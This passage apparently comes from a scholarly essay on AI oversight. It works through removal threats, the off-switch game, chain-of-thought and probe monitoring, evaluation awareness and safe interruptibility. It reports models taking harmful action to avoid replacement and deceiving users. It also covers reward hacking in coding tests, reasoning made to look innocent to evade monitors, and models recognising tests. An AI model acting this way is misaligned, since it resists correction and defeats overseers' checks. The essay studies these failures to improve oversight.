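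In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, Fearon (2012, first published 1999) doubts that deterrence is the main purpose of elections. He defines a person as accountable to another if she is obliged to act on the other's behalf and the other can punish or reward her for how she does it. He argues that voters often do better to use an election to choose between good and bad types of politician than to punish. This is more plausible when voters can observe little of what politicians do and when the candidates really differ.

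When voters cannot see what an official does, they are better served by one who shares their aims than by one who fears removal, because an official who shares their aims does not need watching. But voters also need information to choose such an official, and a candidate with bad aims has a strong incentive to imitate a good one until the election is over. People choosing among successive AI models face the same difficulty.

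### Pleasing the overseer

The threat of removal can change conduct for the worse, because an agent who fears dismissal has a reason to do what looks right to the person who decides on it. Maskin and Tirole argue in *The Politician and the Judge* that re-election lets the public screen and discipline officials, but may lead them to pander to public opinion and give too little weight to the welfare of minorities. They therefore ask which decisions should go to removable officials, which to officials the public cannot remove, and which to the public itself. In 2001, Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts had already modelled a similar temptation for leaders to follow popular opinion even when they have better information.

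Suppose the coding agent discovers a flaw in the log-in module that will delay the release. If the engineer tends to replace agents that report bad news, an agent with something to lose will keep quiet about the flaw. Watching it more closely may not help. In 2005 the economist Andrea Prat showed that a principal can become worse off by observing an agent's actions rather than their consequences. The agent then does what people expect a competent agent to do and ignores private knowledge that suggests acting differently. This is consistent with Holmstrom's result, because his agent hides only his effort and has no reputation for ability to protect.

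Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, uses a much older case to explain how fear corrupts reports. According to the historian Sima Qian, Zhao Gao, the chancellor of the Qin dynasty's Second Emperor, brought a deer to court and called it a horse. Some officials agreed, some kept silent, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later had those who called it a deer prosecuted. The emperor's powers had not changed, but his officials now feared Zhao Gao instead of him. Niu argues that officials then had more to lose than to gain by telling the truth, and that the emperor kept the right to command but lost the reliable information he needed to use it.

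Niu compares this with training language models on human ratings. Models trained this way learn to produce what raters like, and they often agree with a user's mistaken opinion. The comparison with a terrified court is loose, since the training doesn't require the model to fear anything. AI components can learn to pander from training alone, so their pandering is no evidence that a threat of removal would affect them.

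### A threat needs something to threaten

The legal scholars and computer scientists Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue most directly that AI cannot be deterred. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, they explain that the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, relies on self-interest to enforce loyalty. People keep their duties partly because their income, reputation and freedom are at stake. AI agents have none of these to lose, so the prospect of liability cannot deter them. An earlier version of the paper, *Agents Aren't Agents*, states flatly that AI models lack self-preserving motives. If that is right, V is zero and so is p × V, and even perfect detection would not deter a component from misconduct that offered it the smallest gain.

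A developer might try to fill the gap by training components to value their own continuation. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, cites a related warning from another legal writer, Oliver, who argues that programming AI agents to care about their own resources would create the very problem that agency law exists to address. Kolt adds that some researchers think such a tendency could also arise without anyone designing it.

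The threat of removal therefore deters nothing if V is zero, but raising V strengthens both the component's motive to behave and its motive to prevent its removal.

In the earlier example, V is 20 and p is 0.25, so misconduct carries an expected loss of 5, which just offsets a gain of 5. If the component can halve its chance of being caught by taking precautions that use up 1 of that gain, the expected loss falls to 2.5 against a remaining gain of 4, and misconduct becomes worthwhile. The overseer could restore the balance by raising V to 32, but this also raises what the component gains from every further reduction in p. It also gives even a well-behaved component a motive to resist replacement. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the overseer will replace it with a newer model, preventing that is worth up to 6.4 to a component with a V of 32.

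The threat of removal can still deter a component that has a stake in staying. An overseer who keeps the logs and the stop key entirely out of the component's reach, as employers do with personnel files, could get the good conduct without much of the resistance. But she would then depend on those barriers, and her threat would give the component a reason to get past them. Some corrigibility researchers try to design components that have no such stake.

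### Models told they would be replaced

Telling models that they are about to be replaced can test, at least roughly, the claim that V is zero. Anthropic did this in 2025 with models from several developers. It placed them in fictional companies and in some cases gave them a goal that conflicted with the company's plans. Models from every developer took harmful action in at least some runs when nothing else would prevent their replacement or achieve their goal.

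The tests were artificial. Anthropic had closed off the acceptable ways out, and it reported no evidence of such conduct in real use. The rate of misbehavior in these scenarios is therefore not an estimate of the rate at work. A model might also have been protecting its assigned task, or continuing the scenario the way stories about threatened machines usually go. But the tests are evidence against the unqualified claim that models have nothing like a self-preserving motive. For the engineer, V is whatever makes a component act to avoid removal, so she doesn't need to settle whether the component cares about being removed.

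An earlier study by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, drew the same objection. Its researchers gave models one goal in the developer's instructions and a conflicting one in the user's, and found that the models sometimes deceived the user. Neither study was designed to measure whether the threat of removal improves a model's conduct when it believes nobody is checking. The argument from removal depends on that effect, which evidence of resistance does not show.

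In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and gave models' attempts to avoid shutdown as one of its reasons. The promise lowers V in the condition, because retirement no longer means deletion. It can only work if a model has information about the promise and treats it as credible. If it works, it weakens both the motive to resist and the deterrent, which is a sensible trade for a developer who doubts that the deterrent had much effect.

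### Good conduct without a stake

The dilemma applies to threats, but a component might behave well for other reasons. If it gains nothing from misconduct, b is zero or less, and the condition p × V ≥ b holds even when V is zero. Training might bring this about. Kessler's sense of what he owed the president is a human example of a motive that doesn't depend on threats.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, favour this route. They use agency law to specify harms to avoid and goals to meet, and they reject managing software through incentives and penalties as if it were a person. Part of their solution is the application programming interface (API), the fixed set of requests that one program will accept from another. One of their examples is an agent that sells a firm's product for half its value. If the sales system rejects any price below a set minimum, the agent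 cannot make that sale, whatever its goals. The rest of their solution is training towards desired values. They would add to these values the duties of loyalty and of avoiding conflicts of interest, which they find missing from current computer science.

If such training succeeds, the threat of removal is no longer needed. But inspecting an opaque component does not show whether the training succeeded, and a component with bad aims may pass the same tests as one with good aims if it is patient enough.

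Some misconduct has no motive. Cheong and colleagues describe an agent that reset an entire mail server to delete one email. Another told a researcher that it had deleted certain names from its memory, when it had only removed them from a stored file and still had them in its current context. Neither agent gained anything by its mistake, so no value of V would have deterred it. Removing the first agent could have stopped it from resetting another mail server, but that would be incapacitation rather than deterrence, and it would come after the first server was damaged.

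### Supervision without threats

The journalist Timothy B. Lee is much more optimistic that people can oversee AI agents as they oversee staff. In Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, he responds to a warning by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others that competition may force organisations to cut back on human checks of AI decisions. Lee argues that people have always delegated work to others who might pursue their own goals, and that the methods they developed for this will mostly work on AI agents, some of them better than they work on people.

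His own experience shows why approving every step is one of the weaker methods. When he tried Claude Code, it kept asking permission to run commands whose purpose he often did not understand, and he soon gave it blanket permission for many of them. He puts more trust in the principle of least privilege, which gives each worker access only to what the job requires. Firms apply it loosely to employees because their tasks change from day to day. With agents, a firm can start a fresh copy for each task in a sandbox that contains only the necessary files, then delete the copy if the result is poor.

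Before full release, the code can go through the checks that software firms already apply to human programmers' work, including automated tests, review by an experienced developer and release to a small share of users. Lee expects important decisions outside software to go through similar stages of proposal, review and execution. An agent may draw up plans for a factory in five minutes, but construction will still take months, so a few weeks of human review would add relatively little delay.

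One of Lee's readers objected that sandboxing and human approval work only if the system can neither break out of the sandbox nor talk people into approving its actions. Lee says he does not really believe in superintelligence, and the reader thinks his whole argument assumes this. Lee responds to the evidence of deception by saying that organisations already limit the damage that self-interested people can do. That is a fair point about ordinary agents with narrow access. Whether it holds for more capable ones depends on what they can do to the sandbox and the human reviewer, and an overseer has to check that again with each new model.

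Kolt is less hopeful about methods designed for people, finding that incentives, monitoring and enforcement have no simple analogues for AI agents. Kolt and Lee disagree less about incentives than it seems, because Lee's methods work by restricting what an agent can reach and catching its errors before they matter. He deletes a copy to discard poor work, and his account does not require the next copy to know or care. His case for control does not depend on the threat of removal and would hold even if V were zero.

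That threat can still affect the people and companies around an agent. Kolt cites the argument that makers of AI systems may be highly sensitive to their reputations, and suggests that they might be able to train their agents to take this into account. A firm that drops a model from its permitted list also takes business from the company that supplies it. But Cheong and colleagues point out that a harmful output may stem from choices by the model's trainer, its host, the application's developer or the user, and that outsiders can seldom establish which. For a developer who expects the blame to fall elsewhere, p is also low.

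Managers who sign off on an agent's proposals are easier to hold responsible. Lee expects them to keep demanding plans that people can understand, because they face serious consequences for approving a bad decision and nobody will fire them "for holding too many meetings". Fear of dismissal gives them a reason to examine an agent's work closely, but they can reject only the faults they can recognise.

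## Opacity and knowing when to shut a component down

In 1969, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined an overseer who always recognises a fault in time. The overseer, Black, wants a man called Jones to perform a certain action. As *Frankfurt-Style Cases and the Significance of the First Impression* (2009) retells the story, Black would go to considerable lengths to get his way but prefers not to reveal his intentions. He therefore waits until Jones is about to make up his mind, and steps in only if it is clear that Jones is going to choose something else. Jones happens to choose what Black wants, so Black does nothing.

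Frankfurt used the story against the principle that people are morally responsible only for what they could have avoided doing. Jones could not have avoided his action, because Black would have intervened to make him do it, yet he seems as responsible as if Black had been absent. The engineer with the stop key would like to be in Black's position, because Black can leave Jones to work undisturbed and still be certain of the result.

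### A power held in reserve

Black can have control even though he never uses his power. The philosopher Pettit (2009) gives the example of a rider who leaves the reins slack. The horse goes where it likes, but the rider still controls it because he can pull on the reins. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, makes a similar point about an employer who could fire a worker for speaking about the government but chooses to let her speak. She speaks only because he permits it, so he ultimately controls whether she speaks. On this account, one agent dominates another's choice if it can interfere in that choice more or less at will, even if it never does.

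Pettit is concerned with the worker's freedom, which she lacks even if the employer never gets the speeches he would like. An overseer cares about results, and a reserve power does not secure those by itself. Pettit requires the powerful party to be aware of the power, since people who do not know they have the means to interfere are strictly unable to do so. The same reasoning applies to someone who has the power but cannot tell when to use it. Suppose the worker speaks in a language that the employer does not understand. He can still fire her whenever he chooses, but he cannot make the firing depend on what she says, so his power over her job does not give him control over her speech.

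Philosophers have argued for decades about how Black knows when to intervene. Holton, in lecture notes for a metaphysics course at MIT, distinguishes a "conditional" intervener, who acts at the moment Jones starts to form the wrong intention, from a "counterfactual" intervener, who acts earlier, on some sign that Jones is going to form it. Holton holds that conditional interveners cannot refute the principle Frankfurt was attacking, because by the time they act Jones has already begun to do something different. Frankfurt's argument therefore works only if Black can act on an earlier sign, perhaps a blush that Jones shows only before one of the two decisions.

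Critics such as Robert Kane and David Widerker asked how reliable this sign is. If the blush guarantees the decision, something settled it before Jones made it, and the dispute is about whether he can be responsible in that case. If it doesn't, Jones may show the reassuring sign and then decide the other way without Black intervening. Whether or not this objection saves the principle about responsibility, an overseer with an unreliable sign does not have Black's certainty.

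Human subordinates give many warning signs, such as a draft memo, a hesitation or a reputation for carelessness. The engineer gets no such warning from the coding agent's internal states because she cannot read them. Her stop key works as well as Black's intervention would, but she has nothing like the blush that Black uses to decide when to intervene.

### What an off switch is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a mathematical model of a machine and a human who stands ready to switch it off. It examines whether the machine would leave its off switch working, given that almost any goal is easier to reach while the machine is running. The machine's only goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is.

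The machine is considering an action that would be worth U to the human. U may be positive or negative. She knows its value, and the machine has only a probability distribution over it. The machine can do one of three things:

- act at once, bypassing her, which is worth E[U], the average value of U;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- defer, which means announcing the action and waiting while she either allows it or presses the switch.

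A human who knows U allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. She gets the larger of U and 0 every time, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The advantage of deferring over the machine's best unaided choice is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

which is never negative. It is strictly positive whenever the machine thinks the action might be good and might be bad. Such a machine has a reason of its own to keep the switch in working order, because the human will press it only to prevent something that the machine would not want to do either.

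Suppose the coding agent proposes to change how the log-in module stores passwords. The change has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to the engineer and a 0.4 probability of being worth −10. If the agent goes ahead without asking, the average result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it defers to the engineer, and she knows which case she is in, she allows the change when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The average is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the switch adds 4.

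All of that 4 comes from what the engineer knows, not from the mere ability to stop, since the agent could have stopped by itself and earned 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their result exactly analogous to a theorem of decision theory that information never has negative expected value to someone who can choose whether to act on it. They contrast a human's use of the switch with lightning, which can also turn a machine off. If the engineer pressed the key at random, allowing the change with probability p, deferring would be worth only 2p, which is less than 2 unless she allowed everything.

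The advantage of deferring also shrinks as the machine becomes more certain that the change is good. If the change were good with probability 0.99, acting would be worth 9.8 and deferring 9.9.

### An overseer who makes mistakes

An engineer facing an opaque agent does not know U. At best she has a signal of some kind, such as the reviewer's report or the look of the code. Let q be the probability that the signal is right, whether the change is good or bad. If she follows it, she allows a good change with probability q and a bad one with probability 1 − q, so deferring is worth

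0.6 × q × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − q) × 10 = 10q − 4.

With a perfect signal this is 6, as before. It is 4 when the signal is right four times in five, and at q = 0.6 it is 2, which the agent would have achieved without asking. At that point a warning tells her nothing she can use. The chance of a bad change with a warning is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the chance of a good change with a false warning is 0.6 × 0.4, which is also 0.24. Somewhat below 0.6, a change that sets off the warning is still more likely to be good than bad, so an engineer who understood the odds would leave her key alone and the switch would add nothing. (A signal that was wrong more than 60 per cent of the time would be useful again, provided she knew this and did the opposite.)

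A helpful machine can calculate whether to let a human switch it off, and if it expects her to judge badly, it will serve her better by not deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Putting a big red off switch within the child's reach would be irresponsible, because the car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler can hardly tell when it has gone wrong.

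Overseers make two kinds of mistake, which need not be equally common. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow for this by treating a fallible human as a perfectly rational one who, with some probability, wants the opposite of what is good for her. That probability can differ between good and bad actions. In the password example, let c be the share of bad changes that the engineer stops and f the share of good changes that she stops by mistake. Deferring is then worth 6(1 − f) − 4(1 − c), and its advantage over letting the agent go ahead is

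4c − 6f.

If she blocks a tenth of the good changes, using the switch adds 1.4 when she catches half the bad ones and subtracts 0.2 when she catches a tenth of them.

When bad changes are rare, the engineer needs a far better signal to benefit from using her key. Suppose only one change in a hundred is bad, with the same stakes as before. The advantage becomes 0.1c − 9.9f, so even if she catches every bad change, she loses by using her key if she also stops more than about one good change in a hundred. If the loss from a bad change were 500 instead of 10, she could catch every bad change, block half the good ones, and still come out slightly ahead.

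Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe human error in a way that suits obvious dangers better than hidden ones. Their "noisily rational" human allows an action with probability

1 / (1 + e<sup>−U/β</sup>),

where β measures how erratic she is. If β is 2, she misjudges an action worth 1 or −1 about 38 per cent of the time, but one worth 10 or −10 less than 1 per cent of the time. She gets the important decisions right. That is plausible for someone choosing whether to let a car drive into a river. It is much less plausible for a reviewer of code, because the deletion of a password check may take up one line and look like tidying.

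Developers cannot compensate by endlessly increasing a machine's uncertainty. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerating the machine's uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but reduced the value it produced, and that the loss was greater when the machine had more actions to choose from. This is relevant to coding agents, which have a great many possible actions.

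### When the machine also has private information

In the original game, the human knows everything the machine knows, as well as her own preferences. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a paper by Garber, Subramani and colleagues for the 2025 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, removes that assumption. In its version, chance selects a state of the world, and the human and the machine each observe part of it. The machine then acts, turns itself off or waits. If it waits, the human decides whether the action goes ahead. Both receive the same payoff, so they have no conflict of interest, and both reason perfectly.

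Their main example is about deleting files. A user's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. An assistant writes a program to delete her files. The program is equally likely to be legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. Running it has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

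| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, a user on version 1.0 faces an even chance of +3 or −5, an average of −1, so she refuses and gets 0. A user on version 2.0 faces an even chance of −1 or +5, an average of 2, so she agrees. The two versions are equally likely, so the overall average is 1.

The user and the assistant do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Running legacy code averages +1 over the two versions. When the assistant asks about modern code, the user on version 1.0 refuses and avoids the crash, while the user on version 2.0 agrees and gets +5, for an average of 2.5. The overall average is 1.75, and Garber and colleagues prove that no other pair of strategies does better. The assistant therefore has a reason to bypass the user's off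 switch in half of all cases, even though its only goal is to get what the user wants and the user never makes a mistake.

A user who knows the assistant's strategy can infer from its request that the code is modern. If the assistant asked every time, she would learn nothing from the request, and on version 1.0 she would have to refuse good programs along with bad ones.

A machine may defer more or less as the human learns more. If the human already has all the relevant information the machine has, the machine can always defer without loss, and in the reverse case it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, more information for the human can change the machine's deference in either direction. Garber and colleagues construct a variant with three versions of the operating system, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. When the user sees only the first digit of the version, the best strategy has the assistant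 always asking, which yields an average payoff of 1. When she sees the full number, the average rises to 4/3, but the assistant now asks about only one of its two types of code. Her additional information lets her make good use of a request that singles out one type, so the assistant does better by running the other type without asking.

Better information and a wider channel of communication never lower the payoff that two perfect players can reach, but either can make the machine defer less. If the machine can report everything it has observed, however, it can always leave the decision to the human without lowering the payoff. In the file example, the machine could truthfully name the type of code, and the user could then run the two compatible combinations and refuse the others. The average payoff would be 2, the highest possible.

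In the game, the engineer can believe her agent when it writes "legacy" on the screen, because both players have the same goal. Opacity makes such a message harder to trust from a real component, since she is still trying to find out whether it has the same goal. Garber and colleagues also analyse a more limited user who draws no conclusion from the machine's asking, and they find that giving her better information can make the outcome worse. They leave open how often situations like their examples occur outside the theory. The examples show that a component's failure to ask permission is weak evidence of bad aims, and that asking helps only to the extent that the overseer is able to answer.

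### Testing instead of insight

An overseer who cannot read a component may still learn about it from its record. Suppose the engineer's firm runs the coding agent on 3,000 test tasks and finds no serious failure. If the agent's true failure rate is r, the chance of a clean record is (1 − r)<sup>3000</sup>. This drops to 5 per cent when r is about 0.001, so the firm can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below roughly 0.1 per cent. In general, the limit after n clean runs is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

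A limit of 0.1 per cent still allows 1,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the limit to one failure in a million would take about three million clean runs. The firm would also have to notice every failure. If its graders miss half, the 0.1 per cent limit doubles to 0.2 per cent.

The arithmetic also holds only if the tests are a fair sample of use. If the agent mishandles passwords only in programs that contain a certain outdated encryption library, and no test contains that library, then 3,000 or even three million clean runs would not reveal the problem. Because every instance runs on the same weights, the failure could affect all the customers with that library in the same week.

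Even a sound limit on how often the agent fails helps the engineer decide only whether to use it at all, not which of the next thousand runs to stop. In terms of the off-switch game, testing changes the probability that an action is bad but does not change c or f. A good test record even makes her warnings harder to use, because any given warning is more likely to be false when failures are rarer.

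### Reasoning written out in words

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they act, and an overseer can read it. This is the nearest thing an AI component has to Jones's blush, and on some tasks it is informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) studied an OpenAI model that sometimes made programming tests pass without solving the problem. They used a second model to look for this cheating. It caught about 60 per cent of cases when it saw only the first model's actions and outputs, and about 95 per cent when it could also read the reasoning, which is a large increase in c. But when they trained the first model to avoid suspicious reasoning, it could go on cheating while its reasoning looked innocent.

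*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) reports a less encouraging experiment, in which test questions contained hints at the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning only about 25 per cent of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent. Developers have since replaced both models, but the finding still bears on how the engineer should read an agent's reasoning. If the agent writes that it will delete a password check because the check is making a test fail, she has good grounds to stop it, but she learns much less if it writes that the check is redundant, because it may have left out its real reason.

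The two results are compatible. Cheating on a programming task takes planning, which a model may need to do in writing, while answering a multiple-choice question with a hint in view takes hardly any. Korbak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that written reasoning is most revealing on tasks too hard for a model to do without it. They call monitoring this reasoning a fragile opportunity, because overseers could lose it if developers trained on the reasoning directly or moved to models that reason without words.

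### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network is computing from its internal activity. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway in the network estimated the approximate sum while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. The researchers could show how the model had actually made this one small calculation, and that its own explanation was wrong.

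Anthropic's researchers reported a satisfying account of how a model produced its output for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and said that even a prompt of a few dozen words took them several hours. A coding agent may process many thousands of words in an afternoon. A method this slow can help explain a failure afterwards, but an engineer cannot use it to decide when to shut the agent down.

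Slow methods are better suited to examining a model before anyone gives it a role. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue an objective that it would not disclose, then asked four teams to discover what was odd about it. The three teams with access to its weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. This is good evidence that looking inside a model can find what testing misses, although the teams had advantages that overseers usually lack, since they could be confident that there was something to find and the training data held traces of it.

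The closest thing to a usable advance warning is a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's activity while it runs. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained probes to recognise deceptive answers from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive answers in the test sets, at a threshold that raised false alarms on 1 per cent of ordinary conversations.

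These figures fall short of Black's certainty, as the earlier calculation shows. If one action in a hundred is bad and the stakes are equal, a probe with c at 0.95 and f at 0.01 adds 0.1 × 0.95 − 9.9 × 0.01, which is slightly less than zero. If the bad action meant a loss of 500 instead, the same probe would add about 4.65 and be well worth having. An overseer can also respond to an alarm by taking a closer look, which is far less disruptive than stopping the work. But the calculation assumes that the probe performs as well on real deception as it did on the researchers' examples, and the researchers judged it not yet good enough to be a robust defence. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reached a similar view of the whole field in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), though he would keep interpretability as one safeguard among several.

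### Models that recognise tests

Testing and inspection depend on each other more than they seem to, because a clean test record means little if a model can tell that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to sort 1,000 transcripts into tests and real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 92 per cent for the human comparison group.

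A model that can identify a test may still behave the same way in one as it does elsewhere, but an overseer can no longer assume so. By February 2026 this had begun to stop evaluators from reaching conclusions. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (a report that accompanies a new model), Apollo Research found no serious misconduct in its preliminary tests of an early version. But the model's output so often included remarks that it was probably in a test that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its aims without substantial further work. For a model like this, the 3,000 clean runs put a limit only on how often it fails in situations it takes for tests.

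Developers can make their tests more realistic, but models may also get better at spotting them. Anthropic tried a different remedy on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its researchers found internal patterns associated with recognising a test and suppressed them. The model then behaved worse in some of the tests, so its good record was partly due to recognising them. The method works only for patterns the researchers have found, so the value of the test record now depends on how well they can interpret the network.

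## Interruptibility: agents that do not learn to avoid being stopped

Even if the engineer had a perfect warning signal and stopped the coding agent only when it was about to do damage, she would still have a problem if the agent kept learning while it worked. It would learn from each stop, and might start to avoid the situations in which she stops it, including useful ones. An agent is interruptible if stopping it does not teach it to avoid stops or to seek them.

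The problem arises in reinforcement learning, a training method in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates it with a warehouse robot that can either stay inside and sort boxes, for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in, for a reward of 1. Carrying is the more important job, so it is right that it has the higher reward. But it rains half the time, and whenever it rains on the robot, a person shuts it down and carries it inside, and it receives no reward. Ignoring the time it takes to go out, the average reward for a trip is therefore 0.5, which is less than the reward for sorting. A robot that learns from its rewards will end up staying indoors.

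This robot needs neither a motive to survive nor information about the switch. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) makes the same point about agents that interfere with a stop button. An agent that tries actions at random may find that some of them make its trials last longer and so bring in more reward, without representing the button.

### Interruption as a forced action

The robot goes wrong because its learning treats the person's interventions as part of the task. Orseau and Armstrong therefore build the interruption into the agent instead of its surroundings. When the operator presses the button, a separate set of rules chooses the robot's actions for a while, and the learning algorithm processes those actions as if the robot had chosen them itself. Their interruption scheme has three parts:

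- I, the initiation function, gives the probability that an interruption should begin after a particular history. It might respond to an operator's signal or to the edge of a cliff.
- π<sup>INT</sup>, the interruption policy, chooses the agent's actions during an interruption. It might walk the robot indoors or keep it still.
- θ<sub>t</sub> is the probability, at time t, that an interruption takes effect when I calls for one.

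If π is the agent's own policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, then after a history h the agent takes action a with probability

θ<sub>t</sub> I(h) π<sup>INT</sup>(a | h) + (1 − θ<sub>t</sub> I(h)) π(a | h).

θ<sub>t</sub> is the chance that the button works when pressed, not how often anyone presses it. Orseau and Armstrong let it approach 1 over time but keep it below 1, because an agent that its operator always stopped at the warehouse door would never learn the value of carrying boxes. One schedule they use is θ<sub>t</sub> = 1 − 1/log(t + 1). With natural logarithms, about one press in seven would do nothing after 1,000 steps, and one in fourteen after a million. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) explain in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that schedules this slow guard against an operator who tries to interrupt at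 every step, and that a faster one may be enough in practice. Still, the guarantee is for a button that sometimes fails, whereas the power to remove a component is supposed to work at any time.

The definition compares two values, each of them a total of future rewards in which later rewards count for less. V\*(h<sub>t</sub>) is the value of behaving optimally from time t onwards if nobody ever interrupts again. V<sup>π</sup>(h<sub>t</sub>) is the value of following the agent's own policy on the same assumption. The history h<sub>t</sub> includes all the interruptions so far. The agent is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, some sequence θ<sub>t</sub> rising to 1 ensures that

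V\*(h<sub>t</sub>) − V<sup>π</sup>(h<sub>t</sub>) → 0.

The definition requires the agent to converge on the behaviour that would be best if it were never interrupted. The robot that stays indoors fails the definition because it has learned the behaviour that is best when interruptions occur.

A safely interruptible agent learns to act as if nobody will ever stop it again, so the threat of removal cannot influence its behavior. Its overseer can stop it without distorting what it learns, but cannot use those stops to teach it.

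### One step of Q-learning and Sarsa

Whether an agent meets the definition can depend on a single term in its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table of numbers Q(s, a), each estimating how much reward will follow if the agent takes action a in situation s. After each step the agent receives a reward r, arrives in a new situation s′ and corrects one entry in the table. Q-learning uses the rule

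Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max<sub>a′</sub> Q(s′, a′)],

where α sets how far each experience moves the estimate and γ discounts later rewards. Sarsa uses

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)],

where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next. Q-learning thus values the new situation by the best action available there, and Sarsa by the action that follows.

Take a simplified version of the robot's job in which going out earns 0, carrying a box then earns 1, and the trip ends. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9. The robot already has accurate estimates: 1 for carrying once it is outside, 0 for returning empty-handed, 0.9 for going out and 0.6 for sorting. It goes out, rain starts, and the button forces it to return empty-handed. Q-learning's new estimate for going out is

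0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.9,

the same as before. Sarsa's is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0) = 0.45.

This is below 0.6, so after one interruption the Sarsa robot prefers to stay indoors. More experience will not correct this preference, because 0.45 is also the true average when the operator interrupts half the trips. Both algorithms record that returning empty-handed earns nothing. This does no harm, because it is true whether the robot or the operator chose the action.

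Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by changing only the a′ in its update. The robot still returns empty-handed, but the update uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy, without the interruption. That action would normally be carrying the box, so the estimate stays at 0.9. Riedl and Harrison instead propose moving an interrupted agent into a simulation where it keeps collecting reward, so that it loses no reward from the interruption.

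The proofs for Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa assume a finite number of situations, bounded rewards, learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace, and an agent that tries every action in every situation infinitely often. They also assume that the agent can get from any situation to any other. This last assumption rules out irreversible accidents, although Orseau and Armstrong give irreversible consequences as one reason for wanting a stop button.

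### An ideal agent

Simple table-based learners might be interruptible only because they are simple. Orseau and Armstrong therefore also consider an idealised agent devised by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter. It has a list of every deterministic environment that a computer program could describe, and it follows the best policy for the first one that fits its history so far. It also occasionally explores at random, for longer and longer stretches.

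With small changes, the agent is provably safely interruptible in a weaker sense, which requires the average gap between V\* and V<sup>π</sup> over time to go to zero, though the gap itself need not. The proof requires the true environment to be on the list, so the environment must be deterministic and computable. The agent is uncomputable, so nobody can build it.

Orseau and Armstrong offer this result as a counterexample to the concern that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. It does show that an agent can be very good at learning and planning without learning to avoid interruption, but only if the agent plans as if its own policy will always stay in charge. The interruption is part of the agent, and none of the environments it considers includes a person who can override it. An engineer's agent may well learn about its own stop key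 by reading the documentation.

### Learning from other agents' interruptions

In a team, an agent may also learn from what happens when other agents are stopped. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the car ahead and Bob in the one behind. Both cars earn reward for speed and lose some for driving too close to the car in front. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he does not dare to brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car is never interrupted itself, but it learns to follow too closely because the penalty is smaller than the reward it would lose when Adam brakes. When there is snow on the road and Adam needs to slow down, his brake still works but he can't use it safely.

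Giving each car a learning rule that is safely interruptible on its own does not solve this. The original definition also stops making sense, because the best policy for one car depends on what the other does, and several learners may never settle on a joint optimum. El Mhamdi and colleagues replace it with dynamic safe interruptibility, which concerns each step of learning instead of the final result. Its first condition is that, for some sequence θ<sub>t</sub> rising to 1, the agents still try every action in every situation infinitely often. The second is that interruptions make no difference to what an agent learns from a given step:

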